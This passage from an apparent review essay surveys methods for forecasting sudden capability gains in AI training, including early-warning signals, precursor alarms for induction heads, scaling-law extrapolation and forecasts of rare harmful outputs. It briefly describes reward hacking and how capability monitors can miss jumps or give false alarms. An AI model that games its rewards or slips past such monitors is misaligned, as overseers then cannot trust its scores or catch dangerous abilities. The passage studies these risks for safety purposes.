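Recovery from small disturbances slows before some transitions, but not all. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (Hagstrom and Levin, 2021) uses the example of a magnet. In simplified form, its energy is *aTm*² + *bm*⁴, where *m* is the magnetisation, *T* is the temperature relative to the critical point, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. At *m* = 0 the curvature is 2*aT*, which shrinks steadily to zero as the magnet cools to the critical point. Recovery time is inversely proportional to this curvature, so it has doubled halfway to the critical point and is ten times as long 90% of the way there. Below the critical point, the magnetisation grows continuously from zero, which physicists call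 a second-order transition.

In a first-order transition, the state jumps. The energy has two valleys, and the transition happens when the second becomes deeper than the first. The first valley doesn't need to flatten, so a system in it may recover from small disturbances as quickly as ever until a fluctuation carries it over the ridge. Hagstrom and Levin point out that the abrupt, hard-to-reverse changes people most want to anticipate resemble first-order transitions, but the best-known warning signs belong to second-order ones.

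When fluctuations are too weak to carry the system over the ridge, however, it stays in the first valley until the valley disappears. This happens at the spinodal point, where the curvature does fall to zero. *Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition* (2023) reports both slowing and unusually large fluctuations in an experiment near such a point. The classifiers in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), which were trained on simulated magnets, also did about as well on first-order transitions as on second-order ones.

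However, the warning before a spinodal point can come very late. For example, in a system with energy *m*⁴/4 − *m*²/2 − *hm*, increasing the field *h* pushes the system from the left valley towards the right one. The valleys are equally deep at *h* = 0, and the left one vanishes at about *h* = 0.385. Halfway between these values, the recovery time is only about one and a half times its value at *h* = 0. It reaches ten times that value when the field is almost 99% of the way to the point where the left valley vanishes.

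### Why slowing down is an unreliable alarm

The theory assumes that something slowly pushes a settled system towards a tipping point, but a network in training is rarely settled. In the simplified account of induction heads in the previous section, three weak components strengthen one another until the ability increases sharply, without a stable state having to weaken first. Even where the theory applies, faster change leaves less warning time. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found that the warning time fell as an inverse power of the speed at which the driving condition changed.

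The warning signs can also appear by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations in constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards collapse. Some collapsed anyway through an unlucky run of deaths. In the 266 collapses they examined, variance and correlation had often risen beforehand, because an unlucky run is itself a large and persistent fluctuation. Someone who tested the warning signs only on collapsed populations would have counted these as successful predictions.

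A weakness of most early-warning research on neural networks is that it starts from jumps researchers already know about. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments that include cases where no jump occurs. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) suggests that transitions driven purely by chance may never be detectable in advance. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) adds that some systems show rising variance and slower recovery without a tipping point.

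A study of beehives shows that a warning sign can be sound in theory but of little use in practice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) showed that standard models of colony collapse should produce slowing. In simulations, the signs were statistically clear in records of 10,000 days, but practical monitoring rarely produces records that are long and dense enough. Real hive temperatures showed the expected trends, but these barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated them slightly better.

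Proverbio and colleagues separate three requirements for predicting a transition. The system must be capable of the right kind of transition, the available measurements must be good enough to reveal a warning signal, and the signal must distinguish cases that will change from cases that won't. Research on neural networks has mostly addressed the first two.

### Oscillations and the shape of the loss

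Oscillations in the training loss early in a run are one possible warning sign. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter change) and weight decay. In one run that generalised, the network fitted its training problems before step 300 but needed about 7,000 steps to solve unseen problems. The researchers took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. A map of that strength across the combinations resembled a map of how well the networks had generalised by step 10,000.

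The oscillations appear very early, but they indicate only whether a network will generalise, not when. High learning rates also strengthened them without necessarily leading to grokking. Because the comparison is between training settings, it helps developers choose settings more than it helps them monitor a run.

A second approach tracks the shape of the loss around the current parameters. The local learning coefficient, *λ*, is a local version of the complexity term in singular learning theory. It measures how much room there is to change the parameters without increasing the loss. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, *V*(*ε*) shrinks in proportion to *ε*^*λ* as *ε* becomes small.

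For example, if a network has two parameters and its loss is *x*² + *y*², the settings with loss below *ε* form a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. If the loss is *x*² and *y* makes no difference, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √*ε*, so *λ* is ½. Making *ε* 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10. A lower *λ* means a simpler model, in which more changes to the parameters have no effect. To estimate *λ* at a checkpoint, researchers sample nearby parameters, favouring those with low loss, and measure how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's.

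*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated *λ* throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model. It divided the run into stages at the points where *λ* briefly levelled off, then checked what had changed in each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow which |
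| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the preceding token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, *λ* fell, so the model was becoming simpler by this measure even as it formed part of a new mechanism. A monitor that tracked only increases in complexity would have missed this development. In a second network, which learned to solve small regression problems, *λ* fell while the network got worse on unusually large inputs. Its performance on typical inputs kept improving and so did not reveal the change.

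Unlike the progress measures built for grokking, *λ* can reveal a change without anyone understanding the mechanism first. But Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up clearly. They located the boundaries by smoothing the curve and finding where its slope was close to zero, which is easier once there are data on both sides. A plateau in *λ* also doesn't show what will come next. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used *λ* to predict a transition before it happened.

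### Signals that do not require a known mechanism

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) track whether the losses on different examples start to move together. A new ability helps with many examples at once, so their losses should begin to fluctuate in step as the model starts to learn it, perhaps before any has fallen much. The researchers record the loss on each of a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training steps and calculate the covariance of every pair. They break these covariances down into independent patterns of joint movement, each with its own strength. Their main signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of those strengths.

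If the losses on 100 examples each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, every pattern has strength 1 and the heat capacity is 0. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.2, one pattern has strength 20.8 and the other 99 have strength 0.8, which gives a heat capacity of about 4. Each loss still has a variance of 1, so monitoring the examples one by one would not detect the change.

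Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on deep linear networks (a simplified type that can be analysed mathematically), grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. It worked as an early sign in essentially all of these, but the researchers already knew where each transition was. The calculation takes little compute, since it needs only the losses on the chosen examples. Those examples must include some that the new ability affects, so the signal could miss an ability that nobody had considered. A skill learned gradually might also make losses move together.

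Howe says that Hennick and Corlouer reported neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. Howe's own tests of a similar signal, which also needed no labels, show why these matter. The signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but in a confirmation test it gave false alarms in new runs that could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method, which happened to accompany grokking in the earlier runs.

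Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes another signal that needs no labels. It comes from fitting a set of clusters to the network's internal representations without influencing the training. The signal is a ratio:

(variance of the representations in their most variable direction) ÷ (variance within a cluster)

While this ratio is below 1, the clusters all settle in the same place. Above 1, that arrangement becomes unstable and the clusters can separate. Yang treats this as the moment when usable structure first becomes available.

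In grokking experiments, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps of all 15 runs. With the standard settings, the networks didn't generalise until about step 8,900. Three of the runs had no weight decay and didn't generalise within 50,000 steps, but an alarm based on the ratio alone would have gone off in those runs too.

Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay can together be used to forecast the jump, because the wait grew from about 8,900 steps to 147,000 when the weight decay was ten times weaker. But the ratio passed 1 at almost the same step regardless of the weight decay, so the information about timing came from the weight decay, which the developers had chosen before training began.

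Yang also disturbed the training of image-recognition networks. In two of them, the ratio diverged from the healthy run's at epoch 2, about eight epochs before a measure of accuracy did. One of the two ended up worse than the healthy network and the other better, so the early divergence did not indicate whether the disturbance was harmful. Yang trained only one network per condition, so there is no way to tell how far two healthy runs would diverge by chance. Yang also chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and cautions against treating eight epochs as a dependable detection time.

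### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

Howe ran the most rigorous of these tests on the 30 small language models described in the first section. Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the preceding token, and the alarm went off when the strongest head of this kind reached a score of 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present when repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive evaluations. A drop of 2 means the model gives the correct token about seven times as much probability.

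The models differed only in their random seeds, and they acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Before training started, a developer who had seen earlier runs could therefore have predicted the timing to within about 900 steps. The alarm made the prediction much more precise. Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step interval centred 975 steps after the alarm, and the ability appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs.

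The competing rule, based on the training loss, sometimes gave its signal after the ability had appeared, even though its threshold was chosen with hindsight. The models' early, partial success at copying had almost no relation to when the jump came.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability. Howe trained ten on text without repetition and gave the other five only one layer. None set off the alarm.

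Howe then recorded the rule in a public repository and applied it once to each of several new sets of runs, so nobody could adjust it after seeing the results. The last of these blind tests used a revised rule, which Howe adopted after finding that the 975-step gap was not constant.

| Test | What was new | Arrivals inside the forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seed | 15 of 15 |
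| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test, revised rule | Different learning rate | 5 of 5 |

Each blind test included some models that could not acquire the ability, and again none of them set off the alarm.

### When the precursor forms and the ability does not

The alarm worked so well partly because the language was artificial. Apart from the repetition, a model needed only the current token to predict the next one. Attending to the preceding token was useful only for copying, so models that could not copy gained nothing from developing the precursor.

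Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the preceding token also helped with ordinary predictions. Ten models trained on it could not learn to copy, but all ten developed the precursor and set off the alarm, as Howe had predicted.

Howe's solution, specified in advance, was to require both the precursor and some early success at copying at the same test. This combined rule gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs in the trap language, or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. Neither sign was enough alone, since early success at copying also produced brief false alarms in two of the ten trap-language runs where the ability arrived. For those ten runs, the combined rule ranked the arrivals in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

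Dangerous abilities are likely to pose the same problem, because their components are useful for ordinary work. A model has to read code well both to break into a network and to fix bugs. An alarm based on code reading would go off for nearly every capable model, including those that never learn to attack anything.

The small number of blocked runs also limits the conclusion. Howe trained 33 across all the experiments, and the correctly combined signal gave no false alarms. But a signal with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have about a 4% chance of giving none in 33 runs. The third blind test is weaker evidence, because an interval that missed 40% of arrivals would cover all five about 8% of the time.

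### When the training recipe changes

The 975-step gap between the alarm and the ability depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In either case, a forecast based on the old gap would have been more than 1,200 steps too early. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened not to affect the overall pace of learning.

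Howe then compared 80 runs and found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability's arrival, with a range of 74% to 90%. The revised rule therefore predicts that the ability will arrive at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. It passed the third blind test, but it is much less precise than the original rule. After an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule predicts arrival between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the revised one predicts arrival between roughly 6,100 and 7,500. That interval is not much narrower than the full range of arrival times in the original 30 models. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%, or whether it would be the same for other abilities.

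Changes to the training method made forecasting even harder in Howe's 466 grokking runs. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, with few false alarms. It lost most of its advantage when Howe tested it on runs with altered training methods. The alterations had disrupted the measurements that suppressed false alarms, such as the total size of the parameters.

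A simpler measure of what the network had learned kept working under the altered methods, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. Howe got better results by also requiring parameter sizes to fall within a range, taken from earlier research, where generalisation is possible. This combination gave 12,400 steps of warning under the altered methods. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not work on images, or vice versa.

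Developers often change their data, learning rates and model designs from one generation to the next. An alarm tuned on the previous model could therefore stay silent before a jump because the training setup has changed. Howe's results favour alarms based on an understanding of the mechanism over alarms fitted to past runs, although the mechanism is hardest to understand for complex abilities.

### How much this shows about larger models

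The evidence from larger models concerns only the order of events. Howe examined public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another family of open language models, and found that the precursor appeared before the ability in all three. The clearest case was OLMo-2, which had only the precursor after 1 billion tokens and had both at the next checkpoint examined, after 21 billion. Checkpoints this far apart cannot show whether the precursor would have predicted when the ability would appear.

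The forecasts cover one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe states that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have only one run to learn from and no blocked runs for comparison. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical next step. Developers could create one at smaller scale by removing the training data that an ability depends on.

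Howe's blind tests are an exception to the retrospective evidence that Barez and colleagues found across the field, but they concern a mechanism that researchers had already described in 2022. Barez and colleagues note that forecasting is most advanced for memorisation, where researchers try to predict whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training text. They call forecasting underdeveloped for the capability transitions that matter to safety.

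The survey describes one forecast of a safety problem, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high ratings while the real quality of its answers falls. A statistical model used measurements from training to predict reward hacking. Given one case that would lead to it and one that would not, the statistical model would assign the higher risk to the first 82% of the time. That is useful for deciding what to inspect first, but too unreliable for stopping a training run automatically.

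### What a usable warning has to report

A safety team needs to know a warning's lead time and compare it with the time needed to test the model and respond. If Howe's 84% applied to a large run, the alarm for an ability due on day 60 would go off on about day 51, leaving more than enough time for a three-day test. An ability due on day 5 would give only about 19 hours of warning, so the same rule could be adequate late in training but nearly useless early on.

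The false-alarm rate matters just as much, especially when a team monitors many abilities. If a team monitors 200 abilities and five of them will emerge, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms and at most five correct alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of real events detected against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, so that users can see the trade-off at each one.

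The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Barez and colleagues explain that, in forecasts of memorisation, a missed warning means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. Similarly, a safety team could tolerate frequent false alarms if each one led only to an extra test, but not if each one halted a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

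Counting false alarms correctly also depends on which runs count as negatives. Howe separates runs in which the ability could never form from runs that merely ended too soon, where an alarm may have been correct. The ability's arrival also needs a fixed definition, such as reaching a particular test score. Howe first defined arrival as reaching half of each run's highest score, but a single outlier late in training could move that point, and the highest score can't be known until the run ends.

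A forecast should give an interval as well as a date, with evidence that the interval is calibrated. If a team claims 90% confidence, about nine in ten arrivals should fall inside its intervals, as they did in Howe's second blind test. The intervals should also be narrow enough to be useful, since one covering the entire run would always be right.

Finally, the team has to show that the warning also works on training recipes it was not tuned on, using a rule fixed before the new runs began. Howe recommends repeating this check after any change that could alter the pace of learning. The developer of a new frontier model can run the check only on smaller models, because no earlier run will have combined the same recipe with the same scale.

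## Can smooth trends show when a threshold will be crossed?

Howe's forecasts relied on a precursor that researchers had already identified, but most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A safety team watching for such an ability has to extrapolate from something it can measure, such as a test score or the loss. The case for smooth emergence assumes that this extrapolation works. If a gradual rise doesn't show roughly when a capability will reach its threshold, smoothness gives the team much less warning than it seems to.

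### Finding the jump on a smooth curve

In 2022, some alignment researchers proposed using the probability a model gives an answer as an early warning. On seven BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) rose smoothly. Perhaps developers could track the log-likelihood of deceptive or power-seeking answers in the same way, and predict such behaviour before any model showed it.

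Critics asked which value on the smooth curve marked the start of the jump in accuracy. The curve rises steadily and has no special feature at that point, so someone who saw only its first half could not tell where accuracy would jump. In response, the proposers narrowed their claim to say that a rising log-likelihood would suggest whether a behaviour will eventually appear, but not when. Timing is what matters for a capability threshold.

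Defenders of the idea thought forecasters could work out the missing value from the test itself, for example from the number of steps that must all succeed. Forecasters could check their reasoning by predicting large models' scores from small models' results alone.

Another objection was that the smooth curves all came from tasks where accuracy had jumped. If the curves also rise smoothly for tasks where accuracy stays flat, a rising curve does not even show whether a jump is coming. Many dangerous abilities also have no single correct answer to track. There are countless ways to break into a server, and a model may give each of them a probability close to zero until shortly before it learns how to break in.

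### Why the right answer's probability is not enough

Even on multiple-choice tests, where the right answer is known, the probability a model gives that answer doesn't determine its score. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option.

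*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely scores on individual questions track training compute, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, that share fell to 40%. Accuracy tracked compute even less closely, and using the Brier score instead did not restore the correlation.

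Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because the effects of probability shifts between wrong options don't cancel out. A shift matters only when one of those options is close to overtaking the right answer. To predict accuracy well, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But among questions with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

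In Wei and colleagues' 2022 graphs, the log-likelihoods of right and wrong options both rose slowly, then separated at slightly over 10²² operations of training compute. A team tracking only the right options would have seen a steady rise and missed the reason accuracy was about to change.

### Two curves with the same beginning

Extrapolating the score itself can also fail. The table shows two invented abilities, both of which improve perfectly smoothly as training compute increases.

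| Training compute | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 256 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,024 | 51% | 17% |
| 4,096 | 80% | 19% |

Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 25%. Ability A crosses it at about 333 units of compute, while ability B levels off at 20%. At 16 units, the two scores differ by only 0.09 percentage points, but a test with 1,000 problems has a typical sampling error of about 0.4 points. A developer with no later measurements therefore could not tell which ability the model had.

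Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). They fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the two smallest models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Those scores were near zero, so they barely constrained the curve. It predicted almost 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which actually scored 12%.

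### Learning more from weak models

One remedy is to draw on more models. A single family usually contains only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined about 100 public models instead. They could not simply plot scores against compute, because some families get much more ability out of the same compute than others. They therefore replaced compute with a measure of general ability:

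1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.
2. They looked for a few underlying dimensions that would account for all these scores. One dimension, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.
3. They checked that general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family, though the line differed between families.
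4. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the dimensions to success on a harder task.

The curve is based on the assumption that each unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If one unit raises the success rate from 5% to 12%, the log-odds rise from −2.9 to −2.0. The next unit would then raise the success rate to 26%, and the one after that to 48%.

Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to accurately predict several abilities that other researchers had called emergent. They also used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They publicly recorded their fitted curves so that the curves could be checked against later models. But the method needs some models that can do part of the task, because there is no trend to extend when every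 available model scores zero.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed that case by giving weak models a little extra training on the task. This fine-tuning makes an ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model, than it otherwise would. More examples bring it further forward. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on various numbers of examples, *D*, and modelled the loss at which the score begins to rise as

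*E*(*D*) = *k*(ln *D*)^α + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants fitted to the results. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, which gave a prediction for the model without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested the predictions on models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On MMLU, they could predict when scores would start to rise from checkpoints that had used 4.3 times less compute. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

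Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a wide margin in terms of model size. For a difficult programming test, they predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a possible range of 250 billion to 500 billion. There was no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

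Their method also predicts when a score will rise above its floor, which may be well before it reaches a threshold. A team with a threshold of 50% would still need to know how quickly the score will rise from there. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents.

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the task easier instead of changing the model. They show the model part of a worked solution, and vary how much of it the model sees. In simplified form, their formula is

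log-odds of success = *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

where *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the *β*s are constants fitted to the results. More help therefore has much the same effect as more compute. After fitting the formula to small models at many levels of help, the forecaster sets *H* to zero and *C* to the size of the large model. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling, so it can describe an ability that levels off early, like ability B.

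Hints produce usable scores from very weak models. In Delphi, a family of models built for studying scale, scores on GSM8K stayed near the floor until training compute reached about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Across the mathematics tests and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 to 4.3 percentage points. In the Qwen2.5 example, the error fell from 88 to 3 points.

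The most accurate long-range forecast used another model, which had seen the solution, to steer the answers word by word. The researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 points of its true value, 25.9%. This accuracy depended partly on repeating the training of most model sizes with different random seeds. With only the original seeds, the method's forecasts missed by 10.2 points on average instead of 3.3.

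The method requires a correct solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on safety tests. For agents, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. A team could do this for a known way of breaking into a test network, but not for an attack that nobody has worked out.

### How often scores follow a predictable trend

Scores on many tasks don't follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to relate them to the loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

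The 39% figure is the share of tasks that closely fit one kind of trend, not the share of forecasts that came true. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but the methods above can sometimes predict them, so a good forecaster might succeed on more than 39% of tasks.

A trend can also change when the experimental setup changes. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them showed different results. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer who changes a test's format, or even the number of answer options, can't assume that the earlier curve still applies.

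More recent results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute if the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on other models' public checkpoints to predict how accuracy curves continue. Its average error was 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for extrapolation with S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

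A low average error can hide a large miss, possibly on the only forecast that matters to a safety team. If 65 of 66 forecasts missed by one percentage point and the last missed by 66, the average error would still be just under 2 points.

Relative errors can mislead too. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tests a common two-step method of predicting a large model's loss on a task, then using that loss to predict its accuracy. The paper divides the size of each error by the true score, so predicting 3% when the truth is 2% is a 50% error, while predicting 24% when the truth is 26% is only an 8% error. With a threshold of 25%, the second prediction would let a dangerous model through, despite its smaller relative error.

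### From finished models to checkpoints

Most of these results compare finished models at different scales, but a team testing checkpoints needs to know what will happen later in the same run. Pretraining loss links scale to progress within a run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design. Snell and colleagues found something similar in checkpoints from models of three sizes, even after fine-tuning.

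A checkpoint partway through a large model's run should therefore resemble a smaller finished model with the same loss. If an ability appeared in small models at a loss of 2.02, a team could expect it in the large model at about the same loss, and test more often as training approaches that point. Du and colleagues reported one such turning point at a loss of about 2.2.

The team still has to predict when the loss will reach that level, and small errors matter because the loss falls very slowly late in a run. Suppose it falls steadily from 2.05 to 2.00 over the second half of training. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss would shift the predicted time by a tenth of the run. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly warns that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

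A checkpoint from the middle of a run also has not been through the last stage of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate in this stage, which reduces the loss further. The checkpoint's loss therefore makes the model look weaker than it would be if the developer finished training there. When Lourie and colleagues (2026) included this stage in their small training runs, the squared error of their loss predictions for a larger model fell by 98%.

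The number of training tokens per parameter also rises throughout a run. The simplest law in the 2025 paper on downstream metrics holds that ratio fixed, so it describes a series of finished models rather than successive checkpoints of one model. The paper also extends the law to other ratios. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* is closer to what a monitor needs because it predicts later accuracy from a sequence of earlier scores.

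All of this concerns pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a model could gain an ability while its pretraining loss stayed the same or got worse. A threshold based on that loss would then be of little use.

### Rare behaviour after release

A model that almost never gives a dangerous answer may still give one if enough people ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from a small test. They estimated the probability that each query would produce the harmful behaviour, then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added more queries.

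"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that if *p* is the success rate of the riskiest of *n* queries, −ln *p* tends to fall as a power of *n*. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds one time in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in queries would reduce it by a third again, to 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000. Those values correspond to success rates of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore foresee a usable attack even though every query in the original test almost always failed.

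Jones and colleagues asked models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, about a third of forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

These forecasts cover a larger number of queries to the same model. A team could make one for each checkpoint to estimate its risk if millions of people used it, but the forecast would not show how much risk the next stage of training would add. The researchers also assumed that later queries would resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their methods when they fail.

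### Continuity and safety margins

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will usually grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort. The assumption does not cover growth over calendar time. If AI systems did much of the research, capabilities could rise very fast and still grow smoothly relative to research effort.

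One argument for continuity is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Progress depends on solving many smaller problems, so suddenly solving one has a limited effect while others remain. Broad measures of AI ability have also been fairly predictable. Owen found that scores on broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute.

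The 39% figure for individual tasks comes from the same work by Gadre and colleagues, so average performance can be predictable even when performance on many individual tasks is not. Whether the average or the individual tasks matter more depends on the danger. The DeepMind paper argues that the main risks require complex plans, so a model that suddenly gained one narrow skill would usually still lack another skill it needed. This is less reassuring if the model already has the other skills.

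The paper also reports finding only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% in one increase in scale. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did so on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had chosen because it misled language models. In both cases, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more. Checkpoints of a single run are usually much closer together in compute, so even these two jumps might have looked gradual to someone testing during training.

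The DeepMind paper acknowledges that better scoring does not fully support its assumption. Researchers often find a smooth alternative score only after the ordinary one has jumped, and one may not be predictable from the other. The paper also notes that some skills, such as coherent reasoning, might make many others possible at once, but it considers it unlikely that crossing such a threshold would have a large effect.

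DeepMind can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. The paper concludes that developers need wider safety margins when progress is less predictable. Suppose a score of 50% would be dangerous. If forecasts of the next test miss by at most 5 points, the developer can continue training until the forecast reaches 45%. If they miss by up to 20 points, as in Owen's results, the developer has to stop when the forecast reaches 30%. If a score could go from chance to 90% between tests, no forecast would make it safe to continue, and the developer would need safeguards for abilities the model had shown no sign of having. The paper calls this economically unworkable as a general policy.

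The margin also has to cover improvements that come after training. If someone outside the company finds a prompting method that makes released models much more capable, users gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety, even if every score rose smoothly during training.

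## Can training be arranged to make gains smoother, and at what cost?

Developers can influence how an ability emerges through their choice of problems, rewards and training settings. But most methods researchers have tried so far make an ability emerge sooner, and few clearly make its rise more gradual.

Suppose an ability is absent until step 8,000 and complete by step 8,200. One change to the training might move the rise to steps 2,000–2,200, and another might spread it over steps 2,000–6,000. Both changes make the ability appear sooner, but only the second makes the rise more gradual. A team that tests every 500 steps would get no measurements partway through the short rise, but about seven partway through the longer one, which would give it a trend to extrapolate.

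### Mixing easy and hard problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model usually learns almost nothing from problems it never solves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how easier problems in the training mixture help the model learn harder ones.

Their theory concerns a small transformer that starts from a given state and must apply *L* changes to it in the right order. The transformer already knows how to apply any single change. It only has to learn where in the problem to find the next one. If *p* is roughly its chance of getting each step right, its average reward is about *p*ᴸ, and the learning signal is proportional to

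*p*ᴸ(1 − *p*)

The first factor is tiny when the model hardly ever reaches the right answer, and the second is tiny when it has almost nothing left to learn. Training on long problems alone therefore stalls at the start. Supervised training, which corrects every step, does not have this problem.

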